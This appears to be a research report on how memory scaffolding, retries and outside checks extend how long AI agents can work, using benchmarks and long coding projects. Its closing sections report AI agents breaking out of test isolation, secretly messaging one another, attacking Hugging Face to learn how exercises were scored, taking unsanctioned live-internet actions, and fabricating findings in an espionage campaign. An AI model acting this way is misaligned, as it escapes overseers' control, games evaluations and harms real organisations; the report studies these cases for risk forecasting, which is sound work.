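Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that a folder for notes, in which the agent decides what to save, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced the company's memory tools in 2025, reports that removing old tool output improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and that adding notes brought the gain to 39%. In a separate test of 100 turns, removing old output cut token use by 84%. Anthropic sells these tools and published the search test's gains without the starting scores, so a 39% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%.

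How useful a memory folder is depends on what the agent writes in it. In an example from Anthropic, two models played Pokémon with the same storage. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like creatures, and was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files at the same point, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three of the game's badges. But the newer model is also a better player, so the example doesn't show how much of the progress came from the notes.

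### Folding, helpers and fresh sessions

Folding gives each subtask a temporary record. The agent opens a branch with instructions, works there, and returns a short report. The scaffold then removes the branch's steps from the main record. In Sun and colleagues' version, an agent could process more than 100,000 tokens while its main record stayed at about 8,000.

Their experiment is unusually informative because they compared several memory methods on one model, both before and after the same reinforcement learning.

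| Method | Search, before training | Search, after | Software, before training | Software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, 32,000-token limit | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Full record, 327,000-token limit | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summaries | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |

Before training, neither summaries nor folding matched a long window. After training, folding scored 2.7 points higher than a long window on the search tasks (four tasks out of 150) and one point lower on the software tasks. Additional rewards for folding well raised its scores to 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.0% on the software tasks, but the long-window agents received no comparable rewards. The best folding agent also made almost twice as many tool calls per search task as the trained long-window agent, so some of its lead may come from searching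 more.

Folding's advantage grew when Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 questions into one job. The agent had trained with at most ten branches but used an average of 32.6 on the longest jobs. The questions were independent, which suits folding well. Debugging is harder for folding because the next branch may need information about a failed repair in the previous one.

Helper agents are like branches that can run at the same time. A parallel version of the folding agent read 110 web pages per task, compared with 80 for the ordinary version, but scored no better, at 61.3%. Anthropic found that using multiple agents improved Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a related search test, by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs.

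For work that continues in fresh sessions, Anthropic developed a well-known handover for coding agents, and ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists the files it uses. A handover along those lines works as follows:

1. The first session writes a list of required features, a start-up script and a progress file, and places the project under version control.
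2. Each later session reads the progress file and the version history, then runs the script to check that the program still works.
3. It chooses one unfinished feature and builds it.
4. It tests the feature as a user would and marks it finished only if the test passes.
5. It commits the change and records what it did, what failed and what should come next.
6. The scaffold closes the session and starts another, until no feature on the list is unfinished.

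The rules address failures that Anthropic had observed. In some sessions, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving the code broken and undocumented. In later sessions, it saw that much of the work was done and declared the project complete. A handover adds delay and tokens to every session, and any information not recorded in the files is lost.

### Retrieval, and why more memory can hurt

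In *Long-Horizon Embodied Decision-Making via Multimodal Memory Compression*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested embodied agents, which move through a physical or simulated space. Each agent had up to 1,500 steps to tour simulated homes and choose the one that met all of a person's wishes. Some wishes were explicit, such as three bedrooms, and others were implied, such as by a remark about cooking large meals. People chose correctly 83.3% of the time, while the best agent, running on GPT-5.4, did so 58.3% of the time.

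GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 25.0% with no memory to 50.0% with text from recent steps and 58.3% with text and images. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of history, accuracy rose by 17% from 0 to 10 turns but began to fall beyond about 15 turns.

Their explanation is that unfiltered history adds noise. An agent comparing two kitchens needs a few observations from each. If the prompt also contains dozens of corridors and several kitchens from homes it has already rejected, the useful observations are harder to pick out. In other jobs, the extra history may include outdated file contents or the agent's own earlier mistakes. Each added turn is less likely to contain something new and useful, while the distraction accumulates, so eventually adding another turn does more harm than good.

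Retrieval should avoid this by fetching only what matters, provided the agent knows what to ask for. Adding a search tool to GPT-5.4's text memory lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 38.9%. With text and images, adding the search tool and a sketchpad lowered it from 58.3% to 47.2%. The same two tools raised accuracy for Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, from 22.2% to 36.1%.

Filtering worked better. Li and colleagues trained a small network to compress the history according to the user's wishes, leaving the main model unchanged. With Qwen3VL-8B, this reached 52.8% using about 3,800 tokens of memory, about seven points above the best alternative. In a separate test of 100 web tasks, the trained filter gave 83% success with 512 tokens, compared with 72% for a text summary with 1,000 tokens and 69% for recent text and images with 4,500.

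The scores in the main comparison are nearly all multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests that each agent attempted only 36 tasks. If so, the 95% interval around 58.3% would run from about 42% to 73%, and a gain of 17 points would be six tasks. The general pattern is plausible because it agrees with the coding experiments in which agents did as well or better with less history. The 15-turn turning point shouldn't be applied to other work, because a turn in a house tour and a turn in a software project contain quite different amounts of useful information.

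### Expressing a gain as task length

A forecaster needs to know how much longer a task the agent can complete, and percentage points on a benchmark don't give that directly. The log-logistic curve offers a rough conversion. On that curve, the odds of success on a task of fixed length are proportional to the horizon raised to the power *b*. If a memory method changes the odds from *o*₀ to *o*₁, the horizon changes by a factor of

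*h*₁/*h*₀ = (*o*₁/*o*₀)^(1/*b*)

A folder of notes raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%, so its odds of success rose from 1.53 to 2.05, a factor of 1.34. With a slope of 0.8, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.34^(1/0.8), or 1.45. The last column of the table converts each horizon factor into months of ordinary progress, assuming horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Comparison | Success | Task length | Months of progress |
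|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping old output instead of keeping it (Qwen3-Coder 480B, software) | 53.4% to 54.8% | × 1.07 | 0.4 |
| CliffCompaction instead of the full record (Kimi K2.6, terminal) | 59.2% to 61.4% | × 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Folding instead of a long window, same training (Seed-OSS-36B, search) | 54.0% to 56.7% | × 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Folder of notes instead of none (Sonnet 4.5, search) | 60.4% to 67.2% | × 1.4 | 1.9 |
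| 327,000 tokens instead of 32,000, no training (Seed-OSS-36B, search) | 28.6% to 47.8% | × 2.8 | 5.4 |

The first three gains are small enough to be due to chance. The last is large because its baseline is an agent with very little room in its context, a setup no serious developer would use today. Published gains are often measured against baselines like that. In a fair comparison, both agents have the same model, training, tasks and budget, and the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method. METR already tests models in scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, which compact context automatically, so a forecaster who multiplies METR's horizon by the full benefit of compaction counts that benefit twice.

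The conversion is crude. Changing the slope from 0.6 to 1.1 lowers the factor for the notes from 1.6 to 1.3, and the slope comes from software tasks, not searches. The tasks are also short. According to the time estimates Sun and colleagues used, 455 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would take a person no more than an hour. Memory may well matter more in a week-long job. The formula also fails completely when one agent has to stop because its context window is full, as on KernelBench.

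A better approach is to measure horizons directly, by running the same agent with and without the memory method on versions of a task that take a person one, four, 16 and 64 hours. If the method mainly prevents forgetting, the gap in the log-odds of success should widen as the tasks get longer. A constant gap would suggest that the method helps in some other way, perhaps by making the agent plan more carefully.

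### Better storage and better use

An evaluator can estimate how much an agent could gain from better storage by giving it exactly the evidence it needs and measuring the improvement. Li and colleagues did this with questions about homes the agents had toured, such as whether there was a window near the sink. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false answers, agents scored 0.556 with a text summary, 0.719 with the trained filter and 0.816 with the exact images.

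Better storage could have raised the summary's score from 0.556 to 0.816 at most. The remaining gap to 1 comes from mistakes the model made even when given the right images, which no memory system would have prevented.

Summaries of coding work allow a similar check. After reinforcement learning, only 0.2% of the summaries in Zhang and colleagues' study lacked important facts about the state of the work, and 2.2% lacked a next step. The agent still failed about 60% of its tasks. The counts come from keyword searches, which miss subtler errors, but omissions this rare can't explain most of the failures. In one example from before reinforcement learning, the summary recorded an unresolved syntax error but recommended finishing, and the run failed because of that error.

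Swapping notes between models would be another useful test. If a weaker model does much better with a stronger model's notes, its problem was deciding what to write down. If it does no better, it has trouble using notes or can't do the work.

### Whether the gains last

Some developers expect models to take over the work that scaffolds now do. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's comparison of three Claude models on BrowseComp with the same compaction set-up. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The whole gain came from the models, but it isn't clear how much of it reflects better summaries, because the newer models are also better at searching.

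Engineers had added context resets for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic called "dead weight" with Opus 4.5. An Anthropic engineer who builds whole applications with agents dropped the resets with that model and relied on compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages, and the coding agent worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program. The full run took about four hours and cost $124.

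The same engineer thinks better models make some scaffolding unnecessary but also make more ambitious scaffolding worthwhile. A first attempt to radically strip down the system made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Removing one part at a time showed that a separate planning agent still helped, as did a separate checking agent on the hardest parts of the work.

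Recent models still gain from changes in what reaches their context. When Opus 4.6 could filter its own tool output with code before reading it, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, equivalent under the formula to a factor of 2.3 in task length. GLM 5.3 Flash, running in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scored 71.0% with the built-in summaries and 76.7% when Nguyen and colleagues replaced them with CliffCompaction. However, Albayaydh and colleagues concluded from their review that extra scaffolding does not uniformly improve reliability.

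These findings are compatible if we separate fixes for a particular model's weaknesses from the basic need to store information. Fixes such as early resets will probably stay useful for one or two model generations. A job that produces more text than the context window can hold will need external memory however capable the model is, but a strong model may need little more than a folder and a simple rule for compaction.

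To test whether a gain from a memory method will persist in newer models, an evaluator can run an old and a new model with and without the method. Percentage-point gains are misleading because a strong model has less room to improve, so the evaluator can compare odds instead. If the method raises the old model's success rate from 50% to 60%, it multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The same factor would take a new model from 80% to about 86%. If the new model reaches only 82%, the factor by which the method lengthens the tasks a model can complete has shrunk from 1.7 to 1.2.

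For a leading model that already runs in its maker's scaffold, a reasonable starting estimate is that better memory scaffolding alone would multiply the achievable task length at a fixed date by 1.0 to 1.5. The upper end equals about two months of ordinary progress. The factor could plausibly be larger if the current scaffold makes the agent stop early or fills its context with irrelevant tool output. The estimate is weakest for jobs lasting several days, because almost all the controlled comparisons used much shorter ones.

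## Adding recovery and checking against real runs of days

Better memory can prevent some of an agent's mistakes, but an agent can also finish a long job by noticing its mistakes and undoing them. In theory, this kind of recovery lengthens the jobs an agent can do by far more than the factor of 1.0 to 1.5 that might come from better memory alone. A run of several days can contain hundreds of errors and still succeed, as long as the agent or an outside check catches the serious ones.

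### Working in pieces that can be undone

Recovery usually follows a simple loop:

1. Save the current state of the work as a checkpoint.
2. Do one limited piece of the job.
3. Test the result against criteria written before the work began.
4. If the piece passes, keep it and save a new checkpoint. If it fails, restore the old checkpoint and try again.

Osmani advises engineers to save periodically, rather than after every step or only at the end. If the pieces of work between saves are tiny, the agent spends much of its time saving and testing, but a failure in a huge piece can waste days.

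When the scaffold restores the files, it should keep a short note of what failed, or the agent may well try the same thing again. Keeping the full transcript of the failed attempt is riskier, because some models make more errors when their context contains earlier ones. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that agents stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed approaches.

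An agent can restore a file, but it can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, so it has to check those beforehand.

### Surviving a crash and noticing a mistake

A run can stop because a server crashes or fail because the work is wrong, and protecting against one does little to prevent the other. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a way to build agents that survive crashes. The software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning, skips the steps it has already completed, and rebuilds its state from the record.

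Prakash's example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer stocked with parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places an order and then waits three weeks for delivery. With durable execution, the agent keeps its record of the order even if a server restarts in the second week.

Suppose, though, that the agent misreads its instructions and orders 1,000 parts instead of 100. Every step succeeds and the record is accurate, so after a crash the software restores the wrong order. Retries can also add errors. If the server crashes after the supplier receives an order but before the software records it, the agent may order twice. Prakash treats durability and correctness as separate problems, partly because an agent doesn't always see the outcome of its actions and because conditions change while it waits.

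Durable execution therefore increases how many hours an agent can run but adds little to its time horizon. A longer horizon requires the agent to notice when its work is wrong, and agents are much better at this when they receive an error message. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. Without an error message, they overlooked details they had read early on and skipped small final steps that had no progress counter. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones.

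An agent that misses an error also saves it in the next checkpoint. Wang and colleagues describe how later steps build on a wrong table or mistaken hypothesis from early in a run. Agents then tend to patch the symptoms without rechecking the original assumption. Restoring the latest checkpoint doesn't remove the error, because the checkpoint already contains it.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes from work in three domains that long runs fail more because agents can't detect their first serious error and recover from it than because they err often. The paper argues that an outside signal can supply the missing recovery. *The Horizon Gap* counts about 1.4 papers on coordinating agents for every one on recovery, although it considers recovery the harder problem.

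### Retries on a 100-hour task

To see how much recovery could add, we can divide the same 100-hour task into ten equal pieces, again assuming a 27-hour horizon and a constant hazard. The agent has a 77% chance of completing each ten-hour piece, since 2^(−10/27) is 0.77. Without retries, it has an 8% chance of completing all ten.

Now let the agent retry each piece once if a check finds that it failed. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *d* is the share of failures that the check detects, the chance of ending up with a correct piece is

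*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

The second term covers the cases in which the first attempt fails, the check catches it and the retry succeeds.

| Recovery | Success on each piece | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 77% | 8% |
| One retry, all failures detected | 95% | 59% |
| One retry, 80% of failures detected | 91% | 41% |
| Unlimited retries, 80% of failures detected | 94% | 57% |

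One retry per piece adds at most 23% to the work on average. Running the whole 100-hour task a second time would double the work and raise the chance of at least one success from 8% to only 15%.

The last two rows show that extra retries can't make up for weak detection, because the agent only retries failures it detects. Smaller pieces can't make up for it either. With a hundred one-hour pieces and one retry each, the success rate would be 94% if the agent detected every failure, but only 57% if it detected 80% of them. As the pieces shrink, the horizon approaches *h*/(1 − *d*), where *h* is the horizon without retries. Detecting 80% of failures can therefore multiply the horizon by five at most, from 27 hours to 135.

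These figures are optimistic because the 27-hour horizon already includes some recovery. Agents in METR's tests run their own checks and fix many errors, so the remaining failures are largely ones they missed or couldn't fix. Asking the same agent to look again is unlikely to catch 80% of those failures, so the calculation applies to an outside check, such as a good test suite.

An evaluator can estimate *d* by planting errors in finished pieces and counting how many the check finds. If it finds 40 out of 50, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 67% to 89%. With one retry per piece, detection rates in that range give a 32% to 48% chance of completing the whole task. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so even the lower figure could be too high.

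### Pieces that fail every time

The calculation also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. But repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail, which suggests that an agent retrying a piece it has just failed is more likely to fail than it would be on an average piece.

Suppose half of all failures come from pieces that the agent fails on every attempt. Its average success rate per piece is still 77%, and the check still detects every failure. One retry raises success on the whole task to only 26%, compared with 59% when failures are independent. Unlimited retries would raise it to only 30%, because the agent always fails on about 11% of pieces, and most ten-piece tasks contain at least one of them.

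*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports an extreme version of this problem in puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, a player must swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a row with one empty cell, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers of each colour. The researchers gave the models a winning strategy and no tools, so the puzzle tested whether a model could carry out a plan.

In one setup, the model worked out each move in a separate call that contained only the rules, the strategy and the current position. This generally worked better than solving the whole puzzle in one reply, because earlier reasoning couldn't distort later moves. But the model also couldn't detect when the position it received was already wrong, so every error was permanent. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. A handover between agent sessions carries a similar risk if it describes the state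 of the work but not the steps that led to it.

They then tried voting, in which the model was asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. Voting works well if errors are rare and scattered. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, usually with the same wrong answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time, the majority of 101 votes will be wrong about 84% of the time.

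| Checkers of each colour (o4-mini) | Separate calls | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

LEAD, their own method, first asks the model for several independent answers. If these disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards any plan that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest on the next move. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right half the time when its plan started at that move, but every time when its plan started two moves earlier. A retry is therefore more likely to help if something changes, such as the starting point or the information in the prompt. Changing the model may also help, because different models found different moves hard.

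This reliability required many more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million per solution, 15 times as many as separate calls without voting. It also detects errors only when the answers disagree. On the largest puzzle for GPT-5.2, the first answers agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of first answers from 17 to 70.

o4-mini's typical error was to drop one checker from a long row, which left the board one cell short. A few lines of code could have caught that by counting the cells. The experiment deliberately ruled out such tools, but real agents have them, and a cheap outside check can be worth more than dozens of repeated opinions from one model.

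### Five large projects

Several published projects have run for much longer than any benchmark task, and most of them relied on outside checks.

| Project | Duration | Agents or pieces | Human help | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 11 days | About 64 agents at peak | One engineer monitored on most days | About $165,000 |
| GitHub Copilot runtime | About 14.5 weeks | 128 pull requests (batches of proposed changes) | People reviewed the code | About $120,000 in tokens |
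| Anthropic's DNA search | 21 hours | About 950 agents | Disputed | — |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions | A researcher built and improved the tests | Just under $20,000 |
| Cursor's web browser | About 1 week | Several hundred agents at peak | None during the run; people revised the system and instructions between runs | Trillions of tokens |

The Bun port had the most thorough checks. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and a test suite that makes more than a million checks on each platform. Two days after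 the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, but the work continued. The new version passed the whole test suite, fixed 128 bugs and ran 2–5% faster. It also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that the tests had missed, so even an unusually good test suite had a detection rate below 100%. In one regression, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

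GitHub worked in smaller stages when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production code. Divided evenly among the 128 pull requests, that is more than 6,000 lines each. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the old and new code worked side by side, with automated tests and human review, so GitHub could keep releasing updates throughout.

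Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. The $120,000 excludes the salaries of the people involved. People reviewed the code during the 14-week project, so it is weak evidence about how long agents can work alone.

Anthropic had about 950 agents search DNA databases, and they found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The agents worked for up to 19,950 hours in total, more than two years, but none had to keep track of its work for more than 21 hours. Errors also have less chance to accumulate than in a software project, because a failed search of one database does little harm to the others. CNN reported in October 2026 that the system's function was still unknown, and that a biologist who had worked on similar systems suspected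 people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler. Each agent claimed a task, worked on it and merged the result. The scaffold then restarted the agent in a new session with an empty context. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, because agents with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem.

At one point, all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel and kept overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini solved this by adding a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files, so different agents could look for different bugs.

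The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines, could build Linux on three types of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a well-known compiler engineer, was generally impressed. But even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC with none. It also relied on GCC for one part of starting Linux, because the code it produced for that part was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter tests but still couldn't remove several of the compiler's limitations.

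Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several designs before its agents could build a browser. A single agent lost track of the work and declared success far too early. Groups of agents with equal roles did little better. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents that reserved tasks through a shared file slowed to the output of two or three. Carlini's 16 agents avoided that problem, possibly because they reserved each task in a separate file.

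In the design that worked, planning agents divided the project into tasks, and worker agents each completed one and reported back. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports that the agents made about 10 million tool calls over a week without human intervention. When Cursor required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could stop all progress because many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. So Cursor let agents save imperfect work and relied on other agents to repair it. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady. In a later run, a major restructuring left the code badly broken, and the agents got it working again within a few days.

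The browser was far from finished. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of an outside comment on the project, describes the browser's display of Google's home page as mostly correct, with badly styled buttons and a garbled tab name. An earlier version's underlying design could never have grown into a full browser, and retrying individual tasks would not have fixed it. Lin blames the instructions for that design.

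### What the successes can prove

A published success shows that a particular model and scaffold, with a given amount of help, can do a particular job at least once, but not how often, because companies rarely write about the projects they abandon. If ten teams each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would succeed, and the public might hear only about the successes.

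The Bun port could easily have become one of the unpublished failures. Sumner began it as a week-long trial and didn't expect it to work. Hacker News user legerdemain quotes an earlier comment in which Sumner gave "a very high chance" that all the code would be thrown out. Carlini tells us more about failures, having also tried the compiler project with earlier models. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

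Most of these projects also had unusually good ways to check the work. When agents port a program, the old version shows what the new one should do, and Carlini's agents could compare their results with GCC's. Browsers have public test suites, which the comment Conffab reposted calls the "cheat code" for building a browser. Agents would probably recover much less well in work that lacks such tests, like designing a research programme. Carlini warns that even in software, it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done when it usually isn't.

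The projects are weaker evidence about memory than their length suggests, because the work was split among many sessions or agents. If Carlini's 16 agents had worked around the clock for two weeks, their nearly 2,000 sessions would have averaged about 2.7 hours each. Cursor's 10 million tool calls were divided among thousands of agents, so each made at most a few thousand on average. Lin adds that the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision.

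In large software projects with good tests, short sessions, shared files and repeated checks were enough to produce working software, so one agent may not need to keep track of the whole job. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that forgetting will stop every project that lasts longer than an agent's time horizon. Whether one agent can keep track of a job for a week remains unshown. To estimate how often this approach of short sessions and repeated checks succeeds, forecasters need trials with the tasks and number of attempts fixed in advance and every result published.

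## Judging whether memory is what limits a dangerous campaign

If short sessions, shared notes and repeated checks can carry a software project for two weeks, they might carry a harmful campaign for just as long. That matters for the idea that forgetting acts as an accidental brake on harm. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The worst campaigns need long, coherent work.
2. Agents on long jobs lose information and loop.
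3. Many campaigns therefore fail even when no safeguard stops them.
4. Better memory will remove this obstacle, so more campaigns will succeed.

How many more attempts would succeed with perfect memory depends on what else would have stopped them. Suppose an agent avoids fatal memory failures in 50% of its attempts at a campaign, has enough skill in 20% and escapes detection in 30%. If these chances are independent, it succeeds in 3% of attempts, and perfect memory would double that to 6%. If memory failures ruined only 10% of attempts, perfect memory would raise the success rate by only 11% in relative terms, whatever the other limits were.

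### Simulated attacks on company networks

Most of the evidence concerns intrusions into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in results AISI published in April 2026. In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range to date, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

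The results below for The Last Ones and for Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The times and costs for Zero Energy come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | — |
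| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | — |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | — |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | — |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The newer Mythos version's lead on The Last Ones could be chance, since each version had only ten attempts. It could also come from a small improvement in reliability per step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would imply 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% rate would imply 98.4%. An agent could gain those roughly two percentage points through skill, with no change in its memory.

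GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its Zero Energy runs, a result too lopsided to be chance. The 95% interval for its true success rate under the same conditions is about 76% to 100%. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it, so this time is not comparable to the five months AISI spent building the range, although some coverage compared them.

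The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if they already had a foothold inside the network but no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The lack of defenders matters most for judging memory, because an agent that nobody is watching can make a mistake, forget it, and try again without consequences.

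The run times are more informative than the scores for the brake argument. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted most of two days, so about half of its runs lasted longer, and every run that finished succeeded. A leading agent can evidently stay on course for that long, at least when retries carry no penalty. GPT-6.2 Astra then needed little more than a third of the time, which reduced the coherent work required for a campaign from two days to less than one.

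### Whether memory explains the jump

The two Astra models may have succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of better memory, greater skill or both. Neither Thesis9 nor Constantin mentions whether all three models ran in the same scaffold, which we would need to know to separate these explanations. If the scaffold was the same, better memory scaffolding can't explain the jump, although the newer models may have used the same notes and summaries better. If the scaffold differed, memory scaffolding might explain part of the jump, but so might anything else that changed. We therefore can't credit the result to memory. In separate work on how token budgets affect success, AISI acknowledged that it couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

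AISI's observations of the runs suggest that skill was important. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. An agent with an excellent record of what it has tried can still fail because it lacks the idea it needs.

Memory may still be part of the explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's performance is sensitive to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on two-dimensional puzzle games tripled when the scaffold kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. The games require players to work out the rules and remember them, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in most other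 work. Still, a forecaster who had seen only the original scores would have badly underestimated the model.

Sol may also have run out of time or tokens. According to Thesis9, AISI said that the model might have succeeded with more of either, or with different prompting. In its work on budgets, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

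An experiment on the same range could distinguish these explanations. Every few hours, Sol would receive an accurate list of everything it had tried and found in one group of runs, a hint about the discovery it was missing in a second group, and neither in a third. Memory would be the likely limit if runs with the list succeeded, and skill if only runs with the hint did. With 12 runs in each group, five successes in one group and none in another would be a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

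### Three recorded cases

Outside the simulations, the public record includes one large campaign that people directed and two incidents in which agents went beyond the limits of a test.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign, and estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, Anthropic considered the group Chinese state-sponsored and counted roughly 30 target organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies.

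In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on security exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined the attack, hoping to learn how the exercises were scored.

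Later that month, AISI had its own incident during an exercise that it ran 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in ten of those runs.

| Case | Duration | How agents kept track | Human involvement | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign (Anthropic) | Active in mid-September 2025; Anthropic investigated for about ten days | Progress files that the model wrote | Operators chose targets and made a few key decisions | Anthropic banned the accounts |
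| Hugging Face attack (Wijk and colleagues) | Message board from July 8, 2026; access ended July 13 | A shared message board and files | OpenAI set the exercises, but nobody directed the attack | Many runs stopped at once; Hugging Face then cut off access |
| AISI test (AISI) | AISI contained it about an hour after discovery on July 28, 2026 | — | AISI set the exercise, with open internet and some filters off | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

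None of these campaigns ended because the agent forgot something. This is weaker evidence that memory isn't the limit than it may seem, because the recorded cases come from the minority that got far enough to cause alarm. Nobody would notice or publish a campaign that collapsed after an hour of confusion.

Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings during the espionage campaign, so operators had to check its results. Better memory would have preserved the invented findings along with the real ones.

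### How the Hugging Face attackers remembered

The attack on Hugging Face is the most thoroughly documented case so far of agents keeping a harmful project going for days. Many of their runs used millions of tokens. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but the messages it had posted on the board remained. The agents built automatic logs to track the resets.

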